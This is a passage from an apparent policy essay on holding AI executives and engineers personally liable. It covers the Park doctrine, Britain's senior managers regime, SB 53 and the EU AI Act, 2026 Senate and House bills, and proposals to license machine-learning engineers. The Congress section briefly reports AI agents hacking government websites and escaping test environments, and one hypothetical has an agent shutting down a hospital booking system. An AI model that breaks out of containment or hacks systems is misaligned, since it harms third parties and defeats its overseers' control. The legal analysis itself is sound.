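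The certificate's value would also depend on the policy it refers to. A company that promised only three tests could truthfully certify that it had run all three. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have let companies write their own policies, but after a catastrophe it would have treated the quality of the policy as evidence of whether the company had taken reasonable care. The company would be liable for a weak policy, but an executive who had accurately certified compliance with it would not.

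## Personal liability for named executives

Certification applies only to the officer who signed. Some laws apply to executives because of their jobs, whether or not they signed anything. Among these, American food and drug law imposes criminal penalties, and British financial regulation mainly imposes fines and bans. The main laws on frontier AI penalize companies instead, although two bills that members of Congress announced in September and October 2026 could send individuals to prison.

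### The responsible officer in food and drug law

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship contaminated or wrongly labeled food and medicine. Joseph Dotterweich managed Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged both him and the company over illegal shipments. The jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4. It held that the offence required no awareness of wrongdoing, and that anyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment could be guilty. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

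*United States v. Park* (1975) established that the doctrine can reach the chief executive of a large company. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse, and in 1971 its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. The inspectors returned in March 1972 and found that some of the problem remained. A jury convicted Park, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

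The prosecution has to prove that the violation happened, that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It does not have to prove that he knew about the violation. His main defense is that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. If he offers evidence of this, the prosecution still has to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Delegating the job did not protect Park, because the same system of delegation had already failed in Philadelphia.

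A first offence carries at most a year in prison, and for decades judges seldom imposed any prison time. That changed somewhat after 2000. In 2007 three executives of the drug company Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty over the misleading marketing of OxyContin and agreed to pay a combined $34.5 million. In 2011 four executives of Synthes, a medical device maker, received sentences of five to nine months over illegal tests of a bone cement. Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company's eggs had caused a large salmonella outbreak, each received three months. A federal appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016, although the government had accepted that they did not know the company was selling contaminated eggs.

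The doctrine's effect on food and drug safety is hard to measure because it has covered the whole industry since 1943, leaving no exempt companies for comparison. Prosecutions are also rare, which keeps the expected sanction low. An officer who knew nothing of the violation may qualify for indemnification under Delaware law, in which case he would personally bear only a prison sentence or a ban from the industry.

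The responsible corporate officer doctrine may already apply to some AI executives. A chatbot that diagnoses illness can count as a medical device, and selling a device without the FDA clearance it needs violates the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a company launched its medical chatbot before getting that clearance, its chief executive could be guilty without having read any test reports. No such rule covers general-purpose models.

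### Britain's senior managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give the regulators a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business for which that manager is accountable. Firms must also certify each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

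When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was in charge. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, it can penalize that manager if it proves that he did not take the steps that a person in his position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament first passed a version that required the manager to prove he had acted reasonably, but dropped it before it took effect. The British rule is therefore gentler than the American one. A manager whose sensible system of supervision fails anyway should be safe from a penalty.

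The first well-known case concerned an attempt to identify an anonymous letter writer and had little to do with supervision. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters about a senior recruit whom its chief executive, Jes Staley, had brought in. Staley tried to find out who had written one of them, and the bank's security team sought help from an American law enforcement agency. In May 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him £642,430, roughly two months' pay, for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000. The regulators had personally penalized a chief executive for endangering the anonymity on which internal reporting depends, but employees could also see that he kept his job, which he held until 2021.

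The second case is closer to what an AI executive might face. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. SABIS, a company in the same banking group, had built and run the system with many subcontractors. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised SABIS adequately. He had relied on a letter in which SABIS mostly stated what it expected to achieve, when he should have asked for evidence that it was ready.

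Abarca did not have to understand every line of the system, but he did have to ask what SABIS had tested and what remained undone. The same is true of an executive who certifies that an AI system is safe. A hospital's technology chief who accepts a vendor's assurance that its AI agent is safe, without asking those questions, makes the same mistake as Abarca.

Abarca appears to have been only the second senior manager fined under the regime, seven years after it began. The FCA later fined Staley again and banned him from senior roles in finance for misleading it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million. Based on the public record, a senior manager's chance of being fined in any year is very small. Investigations that end without a penalty may also frighten managers, but most are confidential.

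The regime may work mainly by clarifying responsibilities rather than through fear. In the PRA's own evaluation, published in December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. Those firms were answering their supervisor, and the evaluation had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that bankers behave better. It is somewhat stronger evidence that firms found the regime tolerable. Even so, the Treasury and the regulators set out plans in July 2025 to halve the regime's burden on firms.

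British regulators have chosen to apply the existing senior managers regime to AI. In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether they should create a separate senior manager role for AI, and most respondents, many of them financial firms, thought the existing structure was enough. In September 2025 the FCA said that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing regimes, including the one for senior managers. Parliament's Treasury Committee found this too vague, and in January 2026 it asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance a senior manager needs about an AI system that later harms customers. Without that guidance, managers can hardly be confident that they have taken reasonable steps to oversee a model whose reasoning nobody can fully explain.

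### Who pays under the current AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the first state laws on frontier AI safety, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. All three regulate the developer. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It must not make materially false statements about those risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the developer for each violation. The law does not require a named executive to certify the framework or set a fine for an executive who ignores it.

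The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes similar duties for developers, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audit requirement applies to the developer and includes no personal penalty for an executive who disregards the findings.

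$1 million is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. The European Union's AI Act allows much bigger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million.

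Under the AI Act, a company that puts a high-risk system on the market, such as one that screens job applicants, must draw up a signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration gives the signer's name and job and states on whose behalf they sign. The company takes on the legal responsibility, and the Act has no separate penalty for the signer. An individual can be a "provider" under the Act, so an inventor who sells a system under her own name could be fined, but an employee is not the provider of a company's system. Each member state also sets its own penalties for many breaches, so national law could go further.

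The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at every level of the organization. This resembles the British statement of responsibilities, except that a British regulator can use the statement against the manager.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

In September 2026, as AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked government websites and other organizations, senators asked whether existing law made anyone criminally liable. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, probably does not. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at the labs told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The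 legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to the statute as it stands. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports of OpenAI's incidents would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first lab whose agents broke out could defend itself by saying it had not known they might. His argument is persuasive about labs' knowledge of the general danger, but it is weaker as proof in a particular case, because a lab that knows its agents sometimes escape may still believe that a given test environment will contain them.

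Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would impose civil and criminal penalties when agents hack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report gives more of the terms (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases.

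"Should have known" is the standard in negligence suits, and a low one for a criminal conviction. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the day before the hearing, Hawley spoke of making companies liable for reckless design, which is a higher standard. The difference would decide many cases, because a lab that had merely tested its safeguards badly would be guilty only under the lower standard.

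Murphy said that executives could face jail if their products did damage. The reported terms cover "operators" and "developers", so an executive's liability would depend on whether a court treated her as one of these or only as an employee of one. Suppose the head of testing at a lab asks for two more weeks to seal the test environment. The chief technology officer refuses, and the chief executive never hears about the request. An agent then escapes and shuts down a hospital's booking system.

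Probably none of the three is guilty under today's hacking law. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill the lab might well be, and the technology chief might be if the word "developer" covers him. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, the technology chief would easily be guilty, because he had the authority to prevent the escape and did not. The head of testing probably would not be, because she was powerless once he had refused her. The chief executive might be, because she had ultimate authority over both of them. Under the British test, the chief executive would not be guilty if she had a sound procedure for telling her about such refusals. That seems better, because punishing her for a good procedure that failed once would teach other executives very little.

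Ohm would put more weight on civil claims. He suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue its developer and deployer for damages, and holding both strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Both proposals focus on companies and would affect executives only indirectly.

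The harshest proposal for individuals comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Anyone who tried to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

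The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in one practical respect, because people can usually tell whether they are building one. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models already match skilled people on many tasks, so an engineer working on the next one could not be sure whether the definition would cover it. The penalty applies to any "person", which might include her as well as the chief executive who ordered the work. She would need either a much clearer definition or the right to rely on the new agency's ruling.

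Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, is closer to the state laws. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The largest would also face assessments by licensed outside organizations, which could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill's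 duties fall on the developer, but a framework must cover internal governance, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it. The department might use that power to make each developer name the person who decides whether to release a model.

Another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act, has at least passed the Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved it unanimously in April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

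The White House opted for a pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep the models from hacking, arrange independent audits, and have an independent board committee review the company's reports on its controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). A chief executive who broke the commitment would therefore lose only some reputation.

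A company's public promises can still have legal consequences. Ohm told senators that the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could help hold AI companies accountable, and a company that advertised audits it never carried out would be an obvious target for enforcement. But Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

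| Measure | Who could be penalized | What the authorities would have to show | Harshest penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food and drug law | Officer with authority over the violation | He could have prevented or corrected it and did not | One year in prison for a first offence |
| UK senior managers regime | Manager responsible for that part of the firm | He did not take reasonable steps | Fine and a ban |
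| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developer | It broke its statutory duties | None aimed at executives |
| EU AI Act | Provider or other regulated business | It broke the Act | None aimed at executives in the Act itself |
| Hawley-Murphy bill, as reported | Operators and developers of agents | Operators knew of the risk; developers lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known that the agent could hack | Prison, according to Murphy |
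| Sanders-Casar bill | Any person | An attempt to break or get around the ban or pause | 20 years in prison |
| White House accord | Nobody | Not applicable | None |

### Why executives might need a personal penalty

Giorgos Tsetis, a cofounder of the supplement company Nutrafol, argues in Fortune (*No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, 2026) that AI leaders stand to make billions from their decisions but lose nothing personally if those decisions go wrong, and that companies treat fines as an expense. He points out that an executive can be personally liable for misstating revenue to investors but generally not for releasing a dangerous product. Tsetis invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, so he is asking for more personal accountability from people who run companies he partly owns. However, he also thinks this accountability would earn those companies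 the public's trust, which would benefit his investments.

Suppose the head of product with the $200,000 launch bonus earns $600,000 a year and has an even chance of getting caught. A fine of two months' pay, like Staley's first, would be $100,000. Her expected loss would be $50,000, so she would still launch early. A three-year ban from the industry would cost her $1.8 million if she earned nothing elsewhere, which would outweigh the bonus if her chance of a ban exceeded about 11%. A modest fine may therefore add little beyond embarrassment, but even an occasional ban could change her decision.

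For personal liability to work, the named executive has to pay the penalty herself. The rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbid a firm to pay a fine that the FCA has imposed on an employee, and an American law would need something similar. Even that might not be enough, because cities often paid what their police officers owed where the law prohibited it. A ban or a prison sentence avoids this problem because the firm can't serve it for her.

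Some of the best evidence that personal exposure changes managers' decisions comes from nineteenth-century banking. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks after states began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed than those who married before it. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital and fared worse in the depression of the 1870s. The comparison is a good one because a banker's wedding date has little to do with his prudence. However, the study concerns losses from loans, which bankers can estimate much better than AI executives can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

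Tsetis says that responsibility for his supplements kept him awake at night, made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist, and made sure problems reached him early. Supplements fall under the same Act as Dotterweich's drugs, so ignorance would not have protected Tsetis. Yet for AI he proposes to punish leaders who *know* that their systems pose serious risks and release them anyway, who ignore or underfund their safety teams, or who hide problems. If knowledge were the only test, an executive would be safer not hearing from the safety team. Adopting the British wording, which makes liability depend on the steps an executive should reasonably have taken, would remove that advantage.

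### Scapegoats, departures and paperwork

A company can arrange for the wrong person to be liable. It might appoint a "chief AI safety officer", give her no power to stop a launch, and name her to the regulator as the person responsible after an accident. The TSB case shows a milder form of this problem. Abarca was responsible for the technology, but the board had also approved the migration, and the regulators announced no fine for the chief executive, who had left in 2018. Abarca may have been the right choice on the evidence, but he was also the executive closest to the failure.

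The law can make scapegoating harder. The powerlessness defense in *Park* would protect a safety officer who could not stop a launch, and prosecutors would then look to whoever could have stopped it. A regulator that approves statements of responsibilities in advance can reject one that makes a person answerable for decisions they have no authority over. Neither protection helps much if the company keeps no record of who overruled whom.

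Personal liability may also drive away the cautious people an AI lab most needs. Suppose two candidates apply to run safety at a lab, and each would lose $2 million from a sanction. The cautious one puts the chance of a sanction at 5% a year and wants $100,000 more in annual salary to make up for it. The overconfident one puts it at 1% and wants only $20,000 more. A lab that hires the cheaper candidate gets the one who underestimates risks. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, wages rise when the state fines employees, but everyone is assumed to judge the odds correctly.

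A clear standard of reasonable steps narrows the gap between the two candidates, because the cautious one can expect her caution to protect her. Placing the heaviest duty on the chief executive also helps, since that person has the most to gain from the company's success and is less likely to leave over the duty. Employees' endorsement of the Sanders-Casar bill suggests that some careful people would accept severe penalties, but these employees are few and presumably do not expect to break the ban themselves.

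The remaining worry is that managers will spend their time building a legal defense. A manager who must show that she took reasonable steps has an incentive to commission reports, copy lawyers into messages and hold meetings just to produce minutes. Directors who discussed Sarbanes-Oxley with researchers described much the same habit. In an AI lab, this habit could take safety engineers away from testing and make them reluctant to write down concerns plainly, knowing that investigators might read them.

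Some of this paperwork is useful, above all the log of who approved each release. However, having a document on file may not satisfy regulators. Abarca had a letter from SABIS that looked like assurance, but the PRA fined him anyway because the letter contained too little about what SABIS had actually done.

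## Licences and malpractice rules for machine-learning engineers

Machine-learning engineers, who train, adapt and test AI models, do not need a professional licence, unlike doctors, lawyers and many civil engineers. The body that grants a licence can take it away, so ordinary practitioners in licensed professions face the threat of a ban from the day they qualify. A regulator that bans an executive from an industry acts after something has gone wrong.

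American engineering shows how a licence works. An applicant typically needs an accredited degree and four years of increasingly complex work, and must pass two exams, according to *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011). Once licensed, she must follow a code of conduct that puts public safety first. A state board, usually with a majority of licensed engineers and at least one outsider, investigates complaints and can discipline her, though she may appeal to the courts. Boards share their decisions, so an engineer who loses her licence in one state may lose it in others.

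Licensing makes it illegal to do a job for pay without meeting the government's standards, as *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) explains. Certification is weaker. It shows customers that a car mechanic has certain skills, for example, but people without it can still repair cars.

A licence also gives an engineer a duty that outranks her employer's instructions. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers, describes it in *Industrial Exemptions* as a duty to safety that "overrides all other considerations". A construction company can dismiss an engineer for refusing to approve a bridge, but following its orders will not protect her licence if she approves a bridge she has not checked.

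### The Hyatt Regency walkways

In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The engineers had planned to hang both from the ceiling on a single set of long rods. The steel fabricator found this impractical and proposed two sets, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. The change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, which could then carry only about 30% of what the building code required, according to Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers.

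As engineer of record, Jack Gillum took legal responsibility for the project by putting his seal on the drawings. He had about ten associates, each with six or seven projects, and had left this one to Daniel Duncan. Duncan approved the change without doing the calculations that would have exposed the problem. A technician looked over the fabricator's drawings but did not calculate the strength of the connections either, and Gillum sealed them.

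Missouri began disciplinary proceedings in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, a commission found both men and their firm grossly negligent, and all three lost their licences. Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, explains why an appeal court upheld the revocations in 1988. Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court held that state law made him responsible for the whole project once he had sealed the plans, regardless of custom. It also held that a board, unlike someone suing for negligence, need not prove that the engineer's error caused the harm, and it treated Gillum's refusal to accept responsibility as misconduct in itself.

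Wisconsin, where Gillum also held a licence, brought its own case against him, citing the Missouri order. His professional society was more lenient. Its conduct committee recommended expelling him, but its board suspended his membership for three years, calling him "vicariously responsible" and not grossly negligent. A society can only take away membership and, unlike a state board, cannot stop an engineer from practising.

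Missouri revoked Gillum's licence in January 1986, four and a half years after the collapse. An AI company might replace its model several times in that period, and the engineers who approved the faulty one might have changed jobs.

### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants a similar system for AI. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that harmful AI usually starts with bad engineering decisions, which companies reward and regulators understand too late. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing and managing Covid-19, some within four weeks. Reviewers later judged none ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some. The reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, which Sharma would treat as malpractice.

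Congress would first create a federal licensing board that includes engineers and members of the public. People who build commercial AI products would need a licence, while academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not. The board would decide harder cases, such as whether compiling training data or testing a model counts as AI engineering. Universities would have to teach AI students safety and ethics, which few now require.

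The board and professional associations would then write the standards. Sharma's model for them is the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which thousands of experts took six years to produce. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who fell short of the standards, and a tribunal could order retraining, fine her, suspend her or strike her off. Because professionals are often reluctant to punish one another, Sharma suggests a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards.

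Malpractice liability would follow from the licence. A patient harmed by a diagnostic tool could sue the engineer even if they had never dealt with each other, and no contract could take that right away. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for their doctors, which would give employers a reason not to push engineers into bad decisions. Because the insurer would pay most of the damages, the engineer would have more to fear from losing her licence than from the lawsuit.

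The research exemption leaves a gap, because some of the most dangerous work at a frontier lab happens before there is a product. The head of testing at the lab whose agent shut down a hospital's booking system might not have needed a licence, because no customer had bought the agent.

### Judging engineers by custom

Jurors who apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care can decide that a whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case against a doctor, however, jurors generally decide only whether she departed from her profession's customary practice, as other doctors describe it. This customary care standard also protects a doctor who follows a respectable minority view.

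Suppose a company's engineer tests a tumor-detection system on 1,000 scans from one hospital, as all the company's competitors do. The system then misses tumors at a second hospital with different equipment. Testing it at three more hospitals would have cost $50,000. Under the reasonable care standard, a jury could find the engineer negligent because the extra tests were cheap. Under the customary care standard, she would win because she followed industry practice. Under strict liability, the company would pay whether or not she was negligent.

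In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argues that courts should defer to custom only when the work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, even competent practitioners will sometimes cause harm, and society cannot do without the service. Sharma thinks courts will not apply the customary care standard to AI engineers until a licensing law exists. Choi disagrees because he thinks the standard should depend on the nature of the work, so a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient.

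Choi doubts that AI work will keep meeting his conditions. Engineers have customs for choosing a neural network's structure and the settings that control its learning, but they work largely by trial and error, and he compares these customs to folk wisdom. However, they make relatively few such choices, and they can measure a model's errors on data kept out of its training. Conventional software is harder to test, because a fault can be in any of an enormous number of paths through the code. If experts come to agree on basic standards for AI, jurors can apply the reasonable care standard and the profession needs no special deference. Choi also thought that society did not yet depend on AI. He compared it to early aviation, when American law made operators pay for crashes regardless of fault, and favored strict liability for the time being.

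Choi's third condition is easier to meet now than in 2024, because far more people and businesses rely on AI. His point about testing was strongest for systems that classify things, such as those that read scans. He accepted that generated text or images are much harder to check, and an agent that can take thousands of different actions is harder still. Engineers who test agents therefore probably use more judgment than he assumed.

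However, the customary care standard would be a weak deterrent in an industry with few leading companies. If five labs cut their safety testing from six weeks to two, two weeks becomes the custom, and an engineer who follows it is safe from a malpractice claim. The court in Gillum's case could ignore custom because a statute overrode it. An AI licensing law would need written minimum standards so that courts could do the same.

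### Texas licenses software engineers

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. Its engineering board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help with the examinations. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

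ACM (2002) gave two main reasons for opposing licences for software engineers. Candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The public would also take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and the field knew too little to promise that. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column about the council's decision, explains that software had no equivalent of a building code. Some members of the ACM's advisory panel had hoped licensing would help the field mature, but the council thought the possible harm outweighed any benefit.

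In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two Rice professors who had been skeptical of licensing from the start concluded after four years that it had had "practically no effect". No student had asked them about it, and former students at Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a national licensing examination for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In 2018 the council decided to end it after the April 2019 sitting. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 first-time candidates took it in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. An NCEES director said it was hard to attract candidates when state boards were not regulating the profession. IEEE-USA blamed a compulsory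 general engineering examination, saying that many good software engineers had the wrong background for it.

This history shows that few engineers will take an exam that neither the law nor their employer requires. It provides little evidence about whether a compulsory licence would make software safer, because most software engineers never needed one.

The ACM's objection that nobody knew what to test is harder to answer. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid the worst practices before it agrees on the best ones. For example, no competent engineer would use weather data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz. That is a good reason to let a board punish obvious incompetence, but a licence might still give patients false assurance that an engineer's chatbot was safe.

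### The industrial exemption

A more basic weakness of the Texas rule, according to the ACM column, was that it covered consultants but not the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems. Most American states have a similar exception, known as the industrial exemption, which typically lets manufacturers and some utilities employ unlicensed engineers to design their products and equipment. Musselman and colleagues counted 14 states without one in 2011.

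Hur and colleagues write that the exemption began as a political bargain in the first half of the twentieth century, when states were passing engineering laws. Employers mostly opposed strict rules but accepted licensing if they could still use unlicensed engineers for most tasks. As a result, engineers who design buildings are much more likely to have a licence than those who design products. In 2012 about 31% of American civil engineers had one, compared with 9% of electrical and industrial engineers. In *Unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations*, a post on a civil engineers' forum, one engineer estimates that up to 80% of American engineers work where professional codes often do not apply.

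ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, defended the exemption by arguing that the public already had adequate protection, and that a company working in several states would have to pay for several licences for each engineer without making anyone safer. The argument is reasonable for a product that regulators test before sale or that injures people in obvious ways, because the manufacturer has reasons to be careful. It is weaker for a general-purpose AI model, which no American regulator must approve and whose harms can be hard to trace.

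Disasters have sometimes narrowed the exemption. Six years after the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, federal regulators required a licensed engineer to review and certify certain changes to a well's casing and cement, according to *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017).

Almost every engineer at a frontier lab works for a company that makes a product. If an AI licensing law exempted such employees, as engineering licensing laws usually do, it would cover freelance consultants but almost no lab engineers. Sharma's plan has no such exemption, so AI companies would probably fight it as manufacturers fought the engineering laws.

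### An engineer told to skip a test

Suppose Sharma's plan is law, and the company with the medical chatbot needs a licensed engineer to approve the launch. Tests of the chatbot's advice on drug doses will take three more weeks, but the head of product tells the engineer to skip them and sign today.

A licence gives an engineer grounds to refuse when her employer wants to skip tests. Sharma compares her to a doctor whose hospital wants her to see twice as many patients. The doctor can reply that this would be malpractice. The engineer can likewise point to a written standard that requires the tests, so her refusal no longer looks like a personal opinion about risk. Without such a standard she would have to rely on custom, which would give her little support if other companies also skipped the tests.

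If the engineer signs, the Hyatt case suggests that the board could find her grossly negligent for sealing work she had not properly checked. Her manager's order would be a poor excuse because the duty was hers. The board could act before a patient took the wrong dose, since discipline does not require proof that the error caused harm.

The engineer's choice still depends on how likely she is to lose her licence. She might lose her job and $150,000 in pay if she refuses, and $2 million over her career if she complies and loses her licence. If she considered only money, she would refuse only if she put the chance of losing her licence above 7.5%. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards have too little staff and money to monitor doctors properly. An AI board with the same problem might revoke too few licences to bring the risk close to 7.5%.

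The company could also look for someone else to sign. If it employs 20 licensed engineers and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one will agree. Hearing about her refusal might embolden colleagues to refuse too, or frighten them into signing. A licensing law could make this search harder by requiring the company to report every refusal to the board and show it to the next engineer it asks.

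The head of product, who gave the order, has no licence to lose. Missouri partly addressed this by licensing the engineering firm as well as its engineers, so the firm also lost its right to practise. An AI company that could lose its licence would have a strong reason not to overrule its signer. Sharma opposes licensing companies instead of engineers because she thinks it would concentrate talent in the largest companies. Licensing both would avoid some of that problem, since engineers could still take their own licences to a rival or a start-up.

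On balance, the licence would give the engineer real power only if the company could not legally launch without a signature or quietly replace her, and also stood to lose something itself. Otherwise it would mainly settle in advance who takes the blame. The Hyatt case does not show that licensed engineers stand up to their employers, because nobody ordered Gillum to skip a check.

### Teams, borders and newcomers

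Hundreds of people may work on one AI model, so it is doubtful that any single engineer can answer for it. To solve this many-hands problem, Sharma proposes a seal like Gillum's, which would make the final approver responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. She relies on the civil engineering society's decision that Gillum was "vicariously responsible", but by Hoke's account, the society's board used that phrase when it reduced his punishment. Gillum was nominally responsible for 60 to 70 projects at a time and could not have checked them all. An AI licensing law could limit how many releases one engineer may approve, and hold that engineer responsible for whether the right people ran the right tests rather than for every line of their work.

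AI models now write much of the code at the leading labs, which makes the signer's job harder. If an engineer can read 400 lines of code an hour and AI agents write 40,000 lines a day, she would need 100 hours to read one day's output. She would still be legally responsible for the code, as Gillum was for connections "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". If she followed the court's view that care must increase with the danger, she could rely on samples and automated tests for a settings page but would have to examine in full the code that limits what an agent may do.

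Borders complicate licensing even within the United States, where states, rather than the federal government, usually license professions, so Sharma wants a national board. The board would have no authority over an engineer in London or Beijing, and a company could move its training work abroad. Congress could avoid this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any commercial model sold in the United States, wherever the company built it. The rule would not cover models that foreign developers release as free downloads.

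Licences can also protect the people who already have them from competition. Sharma grants that some licensing rules are absurd. On average, states require ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. To reduce the danger, she would reserve at least half the seats on an AI licensing board for people who do not practise AI engineering, and enforce competition law against the board. Hur and colleagues found that licensing had only small effects on engineers' pay and hours. But most employers of those engineers could hire unlicensed staff, and the data showed which engineers the laws covered, not which ones held a licence. A compulsory AI licence could restrict entry much more. In 2011, eight states allowed people without a degree to become licensed engineers, usually after 12 to 25 years of experience. Few machine-learning engineers have worked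 in the field that long, so an AI board would need to accept other proof of skill.

### The Hinton Oath

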